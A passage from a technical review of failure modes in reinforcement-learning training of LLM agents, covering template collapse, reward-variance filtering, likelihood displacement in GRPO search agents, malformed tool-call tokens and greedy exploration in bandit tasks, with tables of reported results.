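$$\frac{1}{|z|}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x_i) - \log \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \pi_\theta(z \mid x_j)\right]$$

averaged over all thoughts. It is close to zero if the thought fits the other inputs as well as its own. The test needs no separate judge model.

The bracketed term cannot exceed $\log P$, which is about 2.1 for eight inputs. A thought of 300 tokens therefore scores at most 0.007 per token, while one of 90 tokens can score up to 0.023. Since thoughts tend to get shorter during training, this estimate could rise even if the thoughts depended no more on the input. Retrieval accuracy doesn't have this problem. Wang and colleagues partly correct for such changes of scale in the estimate by dividing it by a running standard deviation.

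Neither estimate measures whether the reasoning is good. For example, an agent that copies out the Sokoban grid and then plans a useless move would still pass the retrieval test.

### The proposed cause

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a low signal-to-noise ratio in the gradient. Their argument begins with the part of the update that comes from the task reward. For one starting input $x$, it is the average of the advantage multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability:

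$$g_{\text{task}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\right]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product can't exceed the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. If the baseline is the average reward for that input, the root-mean-square advantage is just the standard deviation of the reward, so

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\|^2\right]}$$

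With a pass-or-fail reward, the first factor falls from 0.5 to 0.14 when the success rate falls from 50% to 2%. If every attempt gets the same reward, the task gradient is zero, as in the uniform GRPO groups discussed earlier.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already proved that the expected PPO gradient for an input vanishes when the rewards for that input vary little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gave a version of this result for objectives with a KL penalty, where the relevant variance is that of the reward minus the penalty. The penalty can therefore still produce an update when the task reward is constant.

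The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the advantage, so their effect is about equally strong on every input, regardless of reward variance. Wang and colleagues argue that these terms dominate the update on inputs with little reward variance, and push the agent towards reasoning that is fluent and varied but not specific to the input.

This is more plausible for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty. The bonus directly rewards variety for each input. If it raises $H(Z \mid X)$ by 0.5 bits but total variety, $H(Z)$, by only 0.2 bits, the mutual information falls by 0.3 bits. The KL penalty pulls each thought towards what the reference model would write for the same input. *RAGEN-2* itself contains a theorem that an agent which stays close enough to its reference model on every input keeps about the same mutual information as that model. A strong KL penalty should therefore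 preserve whatever dependence on the input the reference model has.

The bound also needs a qualification for GRPO, which divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so they stay large even if the rewards barely differ. For example, a group of failed Sokoban attempts may differ only in the small penalties for wasted moves, which GRPO scales up to full-sized advantages. Wang and colleagues prove that the noise in the estimated gradient can then grow in inverse proportion to the reward variance. The task gradient can therefore be large but mostly meaningless.

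### Gradient measurements and the quartile experiment

To test the mechanism, Wang and colleagues sorted the inputs into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient grew with each increase in variance, while the combined gradient of the KL and entropy terms was about the same in all six groups. Both patterns appeared with PPO and GRPO.

The gradient sizes fit the theory less well. *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier draft by Wang, Gui and colleagues, plots the same measurements on a scale up to 24 for PPO's task gradient and 9 for GRPO's, but only up to 0.1 for the regularisation terms. According to its caption, task gradients remain substantial even when the reward variance is close to zero. Noise in the task gradient therefore seems to be a bigger problem than regularisation in a single update.

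A small gradient can still matter if its direction never changes. Over 400 updates, gradients of size 0.1 that all point the same way add up to 40, while gradients of size 1 in random directions mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 20. The measurements don't show how consistent the direction of the regularisation gradient was.

Other evidence also suggests that regularisation does not cause the collapse. In one Sokoban comparison, mutual information stayed stable in a run with a stronger entropy bonus and in a run with a KL penalty, but fell substantially in the baseline. If these terms caused the collapse, strengthening or adding them should have made it worse. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that GRPO training for agents still collapsed after the KL penalty was removed, and attributes the failures partly to noisy advantage estimates.

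In the quartile experiment, Wang and colleagues ranked the Sokoban puzzles in each batch by reward variance and trained four agents, each on one quarter of the ranking.

| Puzzles used for training | Reward variance | Success | Information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
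| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The information measure falls steadily, while the entropy follows no clear order. Success is almost in order, except that the lowest quarter did slightly better than the third, but those two quarters had almost the same variance.

Wang and colleagues changed reward variance directly, so their result is good evidence that it affects what the agent learns. The result is weaker evidence about why, because an agent that trains only on puzzles it nearly always fails gets almost no information about how to solve them, and almost any theory would predict poor results. To isolate the role of regularisation, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the lowest quarter with the KL and entropy terms switched off.

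They also varied the randomness of FrozenLake. As moves became less predictable, the success rate and the information measure both fell, and entropy rose. Randomness in the environment increases reward variance without making that variance more informative, which fits an explanation based on noise.

### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* resembles the filter in StarPO-S, but the number of inputs it keeps can change from batch to batch. It ranks the inputs by reward variance and keeps adding them, from the top, until they account for a set share $\rho$ of the total:

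$$\sum_{i \in \text{kept}} \text{Var}(R \mid x_i) \ge \rho \sum_{i=1}^{P} \text{Var}(R \mid x_i)$$

Suppose eight puzzles have variances of 6, 3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The first two make up 90% of the total, so with $\rho = 0.9$ the filter keeps only those two. If all eight variances were equal, it would keep all eight. In the Sokoban experiments, it kept an average of 3.2 puzzles out of eight. The agent still plays every episode, but each update uses fewer of them, which shortened each training step by 26–41%.

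The table shows peak success rates without and with the filter. FrozenLake here is much less slippery than in *RAGEN*, with 98% of moves going as intended.

| Algorithm and model | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 |
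| PPO, Llama3.2-3B | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 |
| PPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with images | 65.0 → 77.0 | 19.5 → 79.0 |

Wang and colleagues also tested two sets of mathematical tasks and two more algorithms. Across all 40 comparisons, scores rose in 30, stayed the same in two and fell in eight. The only drop of more than 1.2 points was on FrozenLake with GRPO.

Even that drop is uncertain, because the earlier draft gives a gain of 2.3 points for the same entry and the average in the final table still matches that gain. In another GRPO experiment on FrozenLake, with 32 starting positions per batch, the filter lowered success by 5.0 points. Reward variance was similar across positions, so the filter was discarding useful data. Wang and colleagues suggest checking beforehand how much the variances differ, by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio was 0.33 in the FrozenLake experiment,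 and 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, but three settings are too few to establish a threshold.

The filter also stops helping when the environment is very random, because high reward variance then mostly reflects luck. In FrozenLake with PPO, the filter had a clear advantage when up to half of the moves were random, but the advantage disappeared at 80–100%.

The filter's gain on Sokoban varied a lot. With the 3B model, the filter raised success from 12.9% to 28.9% in one experiment, from 15.6% to 23.6% in another and from 17% to 38% in a third. The filter didn't help with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, where success fell from 12.1% to 11.7%. Spreading the same 128 episodes over more puzzles also helped. With 32 puzzles and four attempts each, the agent reached 24.2% without any filter, about the same as the 23.6% it reached with the filter on eight puzzles and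 sixteen attempts each.

Filtering by reward variance worked best, with 38% success. Success was 24% when filtering by total reward, 20% by entropy and 16% by response length, compared with 17% without a filter. Every agent except the one with the variance filter fell below 1% success at some point in training.

One result does not fit well with the theory that updates on low-variance inputs destroy the agent's reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the filter that keeps a fixed number of inputs. When they reversed it to keep the inputs with the lowest variance, success fell from 44% to 29%, which is still well above the 17% without a filter. Under the theory, training on those inputs alone should have produced the lowest success rate.

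### Warning signs during training

The average reward alone is a poor guide. *EvoTrainer* (2026), which covers automated management of agent training, describes a 4-billion-parameter software-engineering agent whose validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3% while its behaviour got worse. Its average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76, and the number of degenerate episodes, such as those that ended without an edit or ran past 60 turns without success, rose from 23 to 194. The introduction to *What Broke & Why* mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

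Entropy is also hard to interpret, partly because high entropy and repetitive text can occur together. In *RAGEN*, entropy declined steadily when training went well, and sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied collapse. In the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026), entropy first fell as the agents learned the required format, then surged and subsided in cycles. During the surges, agents repeated more sentences and selected more product options that weren't on the page.

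*Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents over episodes of more than 75 turns. It treats falling entropy as a problem only if the fall continues after the reward has stopped improving, so that agents are not penalised for becoming confident about something they do well. If the fall does continue, the developers return to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

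Wang and colleagues found that retrieval accuracy in Sokoban fell clearly before success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filter settings, the best version of the information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy. A correlation of 0.39 is moderate, accounting for about 15% of the variation in the ranking, and it is somewhat inflated by choosing the best of several versions. The information measure is still more useful than entropy, which had almost no relationship with success.

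Some individual results are clear exceptions. Filtering by response length gave a retrieval accuracy of 91% but only 16% success, and that run collapsed. Another run, which kept every puzzle with at least a fifth of the highest variance in the batch, reached 45% success with a retrieval accuracy of 36%. Keeping all the puzzles but discarding the less informative half of the episodes for each one raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Checking the format of replies is no substitute for these measures, because agents kept writing almost perfectly formatted replies after their reasoning had stopped depending on the input.

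Monitoring reward variance takes no extra sampling when the agent already makes several attempts at each task. Wang and colleagues stop a run if the variance stays below 10% of its initial level for five iterations in a row. Increases in gradient size and KL divergence tend to be later warning signs. In *T²PO* (2026), both rose sharply as success rates dropped, in runs with different random seeds.

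Developers can also count repeated behaviour directly. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat invalid actions and get stuck in loops. It also reports that penalising actions that lead to redundant information about the environment's state substantially reduced both problems, mainly in small models. Unlike an entropy bonus, this penalty does not reward the agent for rewording the same useless action.

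## Falling likelihood of correct answers and malformed tool calls

Loops and repeated phrases are easy to see in an agent's output, but two other failures appear in the model's token probabilities, sometimes while the reward is still rising. In likelihood displacement, training makes correct responses less probable, or fails to make them more probable. In structural collapse, the special tokens that open a tool call or end a turn become so probable that the agent writes almost nothing else.

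### Likelihood displacement

Rewarding a correct response should make it more probable. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether GRPO does this on mathematics problems. For a problem $x$ with correct responses $y_1, \dots, y_{N}$, they measured

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

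Likelihood displacement occurs when $\Delta(x)$ is negative or close to zero. For example, a response becomes about 2.7 times less likely if its log-probability falls from −20 to −21.

Researchers sampled eight answers to each problem, kept the problems with both correct and incorrect answers, and made a single GRPO update on each, always starting from the same model. On many problems the correct answers became only slightly more likely, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they often became less likely. The gains were much larger when the researchers removed the penalty for wrong answers, so the penalty was limiting them. The effect was worst on problems whose wrong answers were nearly right, such as a correct result in the wrong format.

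Penalties are still useful, because average performance dropped by 1.3% in a full training run without them. The paper's remedy, NTHR, therefore reduces the penalty only on the tokens in a wrong answer that do the most harm to correct answers.

### Three phases in search agents

Search agents have a more severe version of this problem. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in the Search-R1 setup and followed the log-probability of correct responses. They describe three phases:

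1. At first, the likelihood of correct responses stays about the same, although the reward is rising.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declines slowly. The reward keeps rising and the gradients look normal.
3. After about step 120, the likelihood drops sharply and the gradients grow rapidly. The reward starts to fall, and training then collapses.

The step numbers come from one run, but GRPO training collapsed within 300 steps for all four models tested, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters.

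They also repeated the single-update test at several points in training. Between steps 120 and 140, one update lowered the likelihood of the correct responses for more than half of the questions. This is better evidence than the training curves because it compares the same responses before and after an update. Entropy also rose sharply, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the agent's own output. Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed, so longer episodes don't explain the decline.

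### How a correct search loses probability

The problem starts when GRPO penalises good steps in a failed attempt. For example, two agents answering "Who won the NRL grand final in 2015?" searched for nearly the same words and found the winner. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys", which was correct. The other answered "North Queensland", which didn't match the reference answer and earned no reward. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalised the second agent's search, although that search was as good as the first agent's.

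Such cases become more common as the agent improves. Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a failed attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. The share of failed attempts with a correct first search was low at the start and reached about 60% by step 140.

If the two attempts are the only ones in their group, their advantages are +1 and −1. If they also begin with exactly the same text, their effects on that text cancel out, and the correct search is not reinforced. The same happens in larger groups. With two successes and six failures, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a search that all eight attempts share has a total advantage of zero. If some of the failures begin with a different, worse search, the good search is reinforced slightly.

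A shared penalty can therefore explain why the likelihood stagnates, but not why it falls. For that, the pushes from failed attempts have to be stronger than those from successful ones. The push on a token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is

$$\hat A\,(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token, so surprising tokens get larger pushes.

Suppose the successful and failed attempts both include "2015" in their query. In the successful attempt, the model gave "2015" a probability of 0.9, so the push is +0.1. The failed attempt began with an oddly worded thought ("Bespoken search seem to be fitting solution here"), which made the model's next-token predictions less certain. If the model gave "2015" a probability of 0.2 there, the push is −0.8.

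The two contexts are similar, so part of the penalty carries over. If half of it does, the token's score in the successful context changes by $0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.3$. The token becomes less probable there too, even though that attempt earned the reward. With these numbers, the penalty outweighs the reward if more than an eighth of the penalty carries over.

These probabilities are invented, but the calculation follows a theorem that Deng and colleagues proved about GRPO. The harm to a correct action grows when failed attempts contain improbable tokens and when the model represents the two contexts similarly. The theorem relies on the simplifying assumption that training can set the network's internal representations freely, so it shows how the damage can happen but not how large it will be.

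The process can then reinforce itself, which Deng and colleagues call a death spiral. As correct text loses probability, the agent samples stranger text, which produces larger penalties in the next update. Late in training, an agent that was asked to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham* wrote a long passage of meaningless words before searching, and then gave the wrong answer. Every improbable token in that passage added to the penalty.

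### Low-probability tokens after tool output

The search engine's text also makes the agent less certain. Deng and colleagues found that the model gave lower probabilities to the agent's next response with each additional round of search. Loss masks don't prevent this, because the agent still reads the retrieved text.

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had already described this effect in agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python programs. Training went smoothly when the agent could run only one program per problem, but when it could run several, the gradients repeatedly spiked and performance collapsed. In one episode, the agent's tokens had high probabilities on the first turn and lower ones on the second and third, and by the fourth turn the agent was writing nonsense.

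Xue and colleagues derived how strongly a single token $c$ affects the gradient. Leaving out a factor for the length of the response, the size of its push on the model's scores is

$$\rho\,|\hat A|\,\sqrt{1 - 2P(c) + \sum_j P(j)^2}$$

where $P$ is the model's distribution over the next token and $\rho$ is PPO's ratio of new to old probability. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent writes the likely one, the square root is 0.14. If it writes the unlikely one, the square root is 1.27, about nine times as large.

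The ratio $\rho$ can make this much worse because PPO's clipping sets no upper limit on it when the advantage is negative. If a token in a failed attempt had a probability of 0.0001 when the agent wrote it and 0.002 a few updates later, the ratio is 20, which makes the gradient 20 times as large.

As a remedy, *SimpleTIR* excludes from the loss the whole of any attempt that contains a void turn, in which the agent writes neither a complete program nor a final answer. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and on MATH500, an easier test. For the unstable methods, these are the best scores within 1,000 gradient steps.

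| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Several turns, no filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Leave out the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Leave out the tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn but keep the attempt | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out attempts with void turns | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The second and third rows give some reason to doubt that improbable tokens are the root cause, because removing those tokens directly hardly helped. Xue and colleagues reply that the thresholds are hard to tune, and that such filters still penalise the good early turns of a failed attempt. The second point seems more important, because dropping the whole attempt protects its early turns and is the only change in the table that made a large difference.

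### The LLDS regulariser

Deng and colleagues tried to stop the decline directly. Their regulariser, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good response less likely. For each token $k$ of an action, let

$$d_k = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)$$

so that $d_k$ is positive if the token has lost probability since the agent wrote it. The penalty for the action is

$$\sum_k \max(0, d_k) \quad \text{if } \sum_k d_k > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

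The penalty applies only to attempts with an advantage of zero or more. It is averaged over the tokens in those attempts and has a weight of 0.2 in the GRPO loss for most models.

For example, if the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the action becomes less likely overall, and the penalty is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. If the middle token gained 0.5 instead, the action would become more likely overall, and there would be no penalty. The model can therefore reword an action without penalty as long as the action's total probability doesn't fall. A version that penalised every token whose probability fell scored slightly lower.

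In one comparison, training without LLDS collapsed around step 200. An LLDS weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | With LLDS | With LLDS-MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.312 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 | – |
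| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.480 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 | – |

Deng and colleagues report relative gains of 45.2% for the 3B base model and 37.1% for the 7B base model. The 7B figure matches the table, but the 3B model's rise from 0.312 to 0.440 is a gain of 41%. The reported 45.2% fits a baseline of 0.303, which comes from a GRPO run on a smaller set of training questions.

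Most of the 3B model's gain also has little to do with preventing collapse. LLDS alone raised its score by 15.4%. The rest came from LLDS-MA, which relaxes the penalty on final-answer tokens so that the agent is less likely to answer early. The model searched more than twice per question on average with LLDS-MA, but only once with GRPO or plain LLDS. The extra searches help on questions that require several facts.

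Deng and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are enough once GRPO is stable, citing the fact that LLDS outscored methods that reward individual steps. The best of those methods, Tree-GRPO, reached 0.424 with a 3B model and 0.439 with a 7B model. The result shows that an agent can learn to search well from a reward for the final answer. Step rewards might still help, because none of the step-reward methods used LLDS.

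PPO also learns from a single reward at the end of an episode, but Deng and colleagues note that it is comparatively stable on these tasks. The sparse reward alone therefore can't explain the collapse, and the way GRPO spreads that reward over the episode probably matters a good deal.

### Later tests and rival explanations

*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two remedies and its own method, CalibAdv, on the same search tasks. It counted a run as collapsed when the reward stayed below 80% of its peak for five steps in a row. Each cell gives the average score on seven benchmarks, based on word overlap with the correct answer, and the step at which training collapsed.

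| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2, step 58 | 44.8, step 40 | 49.6, step 292 |
| SimpleTIR's filter | 49.6, step 65 | 46.2, step 54 | 48.9, step 310 |
| Deng and colleagues' regulariser | 54.7, no collapse | 49.5, no collapse | No usable model |
| CalibAdv | 56.7, no collapse | 51.3, no collapse | 52.3, no collapse |

SimpleTIR's filter only delayed the collapse. Xue and colleagues had cautioned that void turns might be a poor warning sign outside their own kind of task. A search agent, for example, can go wrong while still writing valid queries. The likelihood regulariser did much better on two models but failed on the third. Wu and colleagues think it restricted exploration so much that the weaker model never began to learn.

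They attribute this to negative advantages outweighing positive ones for almost all of training. The penalties push the agent away from well-formed text that happened to end in a wrong answer, and there is too little reward to counteract this. Since GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the attempts in a group, the imbalance probably arises because failed attempts contribute more tokens, as in the *Green Eggs and Ham* example.

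CalibAdv makes three changes. First, it reduces the penalty on each search in a failed attempt by the share of its retrieved documents that also appeared in successful attempts. If two of three did, the search gets a third of the penalty. By a strict version of this measure, 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's penalised searches were probably correct, which supports Deng and colleagues' observation that failed attempts contain many good searches. Second, it scales up the rewards on final answers until they balance the penalties. Third, it inserts the marker that opens each thought instead of having the agent generate it, so training no longer changes that token's probability.

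The third change excludes from training the marker that starts every turn. Because this marker appears in both successful and failed attempts, it receives conflicting training signals. Excluding it was enough for Qwen2.5-7B to complete the run, although about 7% of its outputs were still close to gibberish. Reducing the penalties on good searches then raised the score from 52.6 to 56.3, the largest further gain, and balancing the final answers removed the gibberish.

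In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, Wu and colleagues varied the balance between rewards and penalties. When the rewards had too little weight, the agent's language deteriorated and training collapsed. Too much weight kept training stable but led to a lower score. Because they changed the balance directly, this is good evidence that it matters. The result is consistent with Deng and colleagues' account, which also begins with penalties that are too strong relative to the rewards.

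Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, blame the probability ratio instead. If the probability of a token in a successful attempt has fallen to a twentieth of its old value, the ratio is 0.05 and PPO's gradient for that token shrinks by the same factor, so the reward can barely restore the probability. Their method, SAPO, penalises tokens in successful attempts that have lost probability since the agent wrote them. It is nearly the same as LLDS without the check on the whole action, and with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct it scored 0.442, compared with 0.441 for LLDS.

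SAPO's results also suggest that some of these gains are inflated. SAPO gained 10.6 points over the published GRPO score of 0.336. But when its developers trained the GRPO baseline themselves, with the same reward and number of steps, the gain was only 4.1 points (0.429 against 0.388). LLDS uses the same published baseline for this model, so its advantage may also be smaller than it looks. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) similarly criticises research on these collapses for not comparing the effects of the search system, the reward and the training data under the same conditions.

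Other groups diagnose the problem differently. *Turn-PPO* suggests that the uniform advantage contributes to over-training on easier turns. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps on reasoning and coding tasks, and changing how the probability ratio was calculated was enough to keep it stable. Several of these remedies work, and most limit how far an update can lower the probability of reasonable text, but their success is much less helpful for deciding which imbalance comes first.

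### Structural collapse in tool calls

To call a tool, an agent has to write a precise sequence of tokens: a marker that opens the call, the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a marker that closes the call, and a marker that ends the turn. These markers are control tokens, which organise the output and have no meaning for the task itself.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, studied what happens to these tokens during GRPO training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, the version of the function-calling benchmark with multi-turn tasks. A third of the questions were ordinary tasks, a third lacked a necessary function, and a third lacked a necessary parameter. The reward was 1 if the agent made the required calls and left the simulated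 system in the right state, and 0 otherwise.

Hao and colleagues sorted the agent's outputs into four states:

- A healthy tool call has matching markers and valid JSON.
- A healthy response is ordinary text that ends properly and contains no tool markers.
- A polluted output mixes the two, for example a sentence with a stray opening marker or a call that ends halfway.
- A collapsed output contains almost nothing but control tokens, typically the marker that opens a call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn.

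At first, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced mostly healthy outputs. Stray markers then began to appear in its ordinary text, and eventually nearly all its outputs collapsed. Its average score on the test tasks fell from 3.5% before training to zero. Qwen3-1.7B was less unstable during training, but its score still fell from 12.5% to 1.5%.

Hao and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning without enough guidance on structure, which lets control tokens become more and more probable. They show the increase but don't explain why it is so large. One possibility is that training sometimes rewards empty outputs. When a function or parameter is missing, the model should make no call on that turn, so an empty output does no harm and may be rewarded if the rest of the episode goes well.

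Malformed calls also appeared in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trained research agents. When an agent wrote invalid JSON, the system returned the error message and let the agent continue. After about 40 steps, Qwen3-4B produced so many malformed calls that training crashed.

Structural collapse may be related to the collapse of search agents. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the agents first wrote a garbled mixture of letters and symbols, and later repeated a few tokens, often the marker that opens a thought. Entropy rose and then fell. Both kinds of training can end with output dominated by control tokens. Hao and colleagues didn't measure whether correct tool calls had lost probability beforehand. Testing LLDS on their tasks would be a simple way to find out whether the two failures share a cause.

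### Tool use in another format

To check whether a score of zero meant that the agent had forgotten how to use tools, Hao and colleagues tested the collapsed Qwen2.5-1.5B on ACEBench, a different tool-use benchmark, in two formats. In the format from training, it scored 0.0, compared with 31.6 for the untrained model. In ACEBench's own format, which has different markers, it scored 24.75, compared with 26.0.

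This is strong evidence that the model could still choose functions and fill in their arguments. The damage was tied to the tokens that training had changed. But the evidence covers only simple calls. On the multi-turn part of ACEBench, the model scored zero in the benchmark's format both before and after training, so the test can't show whether the model kept any ability to carry out longer tasks.

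### Six ways to add supervision

Hao and colleagues then tried six ways of combining GRPO with examples of correct behaviour. Two begin with SFT, either on correct solutions to the BFCL questions or on ToolACE, a separate collection of tool-use examples.

Another two methods add help within each group of eight attempts. Off-policy supervision replaces one of the eight with a correct solution. Hint-based guidance adds a hint to the prompt for two of the eight, then computes the update as if the hint had not been there.

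The last two alternate between reinforcement learning and SFT. After a period of GRPO, erroneous trajectory supervision fine-tunes the agent on correct solutions to the questions on which every attempt failed. Process reflection supervision does this too, but also trains the agent on analyses of its attempts written by GPT-5-mini, a commercial model. These analyses explain the mistakes and describe how to handle similar situations.

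The first two columns of scores are averages on BFCL-V3 at the end of training. The last two are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ACEBench, whose tools were new to the agent.

| Training | BFCL: Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL: Qwen3-1.7B | ACEBench: format from training | ACEBench: its own format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| SFT on BFCL alone | 16.75 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
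| SFT on BFCL, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| SFT on ToolACE, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0.0 | – | – |
| Off-policy supervision | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.75 |
| Hint-based guidance | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Erroneous trajectory supervision | 20.0 | 23.25 | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| Process reflection supervision | 25.75 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Only the two alternating methods improved both models and avoided collapse. Mixing correct solutions or hinted attempts into the groups didn't work, and it made the policy drift much further from its starting point than ordinary GRPO did. This fits the other findings on improbable tokens, since the agent would rarely have written such text without help.

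Starting with SFT stabilised Qwen2.5 but not Qwen3, which did well at first and then collapsed. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to a formatting mismatch in just a few control tokens. During reinforcement learning, each Qwen3 reply began with an empty thought to switch off its reasoning mode, but the replies in the SFT examples did not.

The alternating methods also had more information than GRPO, because they trained on correct solutions to the hardest questions, and one also used a stronger model's analyses. SFT on the BFCL solutions alone reached 16.75 and 20.0, so erroneous trajectory supervision added only about three points. Process reflection supervision added nine points with Qwen2.5 but lost half a point with Qwen3. The learning rate also matters, since erroneous trajectory supervision with Qwen2.5 worked better at $10^{-5}$ than at $10^{-6}$, a common setting for reinforcement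 learning.

Supervision also made the agent depend more on the format it had practised. The untrained Qwen2.5 scored 26.0 in ACEBench's own format. GRPO alone left that score almost unchanged, but SFT on BFCL reduced it to zero, and the alternating methods reduced it to 8.75 and 12.0. Even in the familiar format, the alternating methods scored 10.0 and 5.8 points below the untrained model on unfamiliar tools. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that will always use the same tools, but it is a serious drawback for one that has to work with new ones.

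## What fine-tuning on chains of thought does to exploration and general ability

Hao and colleagues' alternating methods kept tool-use agents from collapsing but made them worse with unfamiliar tools. Other abilities may also suffer when chains of thought are the training material, whether the agent copies them from examples or writes its own and earns a reward for the result. Researchers measure three kinds of loss:

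- Narrower exploration shows up as lower action coverage, the share of available actions that the agent has tried at least once. It can also lower pass@k, the success rate over $k$ attempts.
- Weaker transfer shows up as a lower score on "unseen" test tasks, which differ from the training tasks, than on "seen" ones, which resemble them.
- Forgetting shows up as a drop on general benchmarks, such as knowledge or programming tests, that have nothing to do with the new task.

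### Greedy agents

Exploration is easiest to study in a multi-armed bandit, a game with several buttons that give random rewards, each with a different average. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters 50 turns with 5, 10 or 20 buttons. The prompt included each model's earlier choices and rewards. Each press brought an immediate reward, so feedback was not sparse.

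With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger models 65%. Coverage hardly increased after the first ten turns. With twenty buttons, even the largest models left 55% untried. The models were greedy, meaning they stuck with the best button they had found so far. An agent that settles on a button that gives a reward of 0.5 never finds out that another gives 0.9.

The 2B model also repeated whichever action appeared most often in its history. When Schmied and colleagues gave it artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times, it chose the most frequent button in 96% of cases, even when that button's rewards were low. The 27B model did so in only 14% of cases.

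However, the 27B model often failed to act on its own reasoning. The researchers asked it to use the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to each button's average reward. The bonus is larger for buttons the agent has rarely tried. The model correctly identified the button the rule recommended in 87% of its thoughts, but after these correct thoughts it pressed that button only about a quarter of the time. In 64% of cases, it instead pressed the best button among those it had already tried.

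All of these problems were present before any reinforcement learning, so training on action rewards didn't cause them. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Schmied and colleagues suggest that the copying may come from supervised pre-training or from the limited ability of small models.

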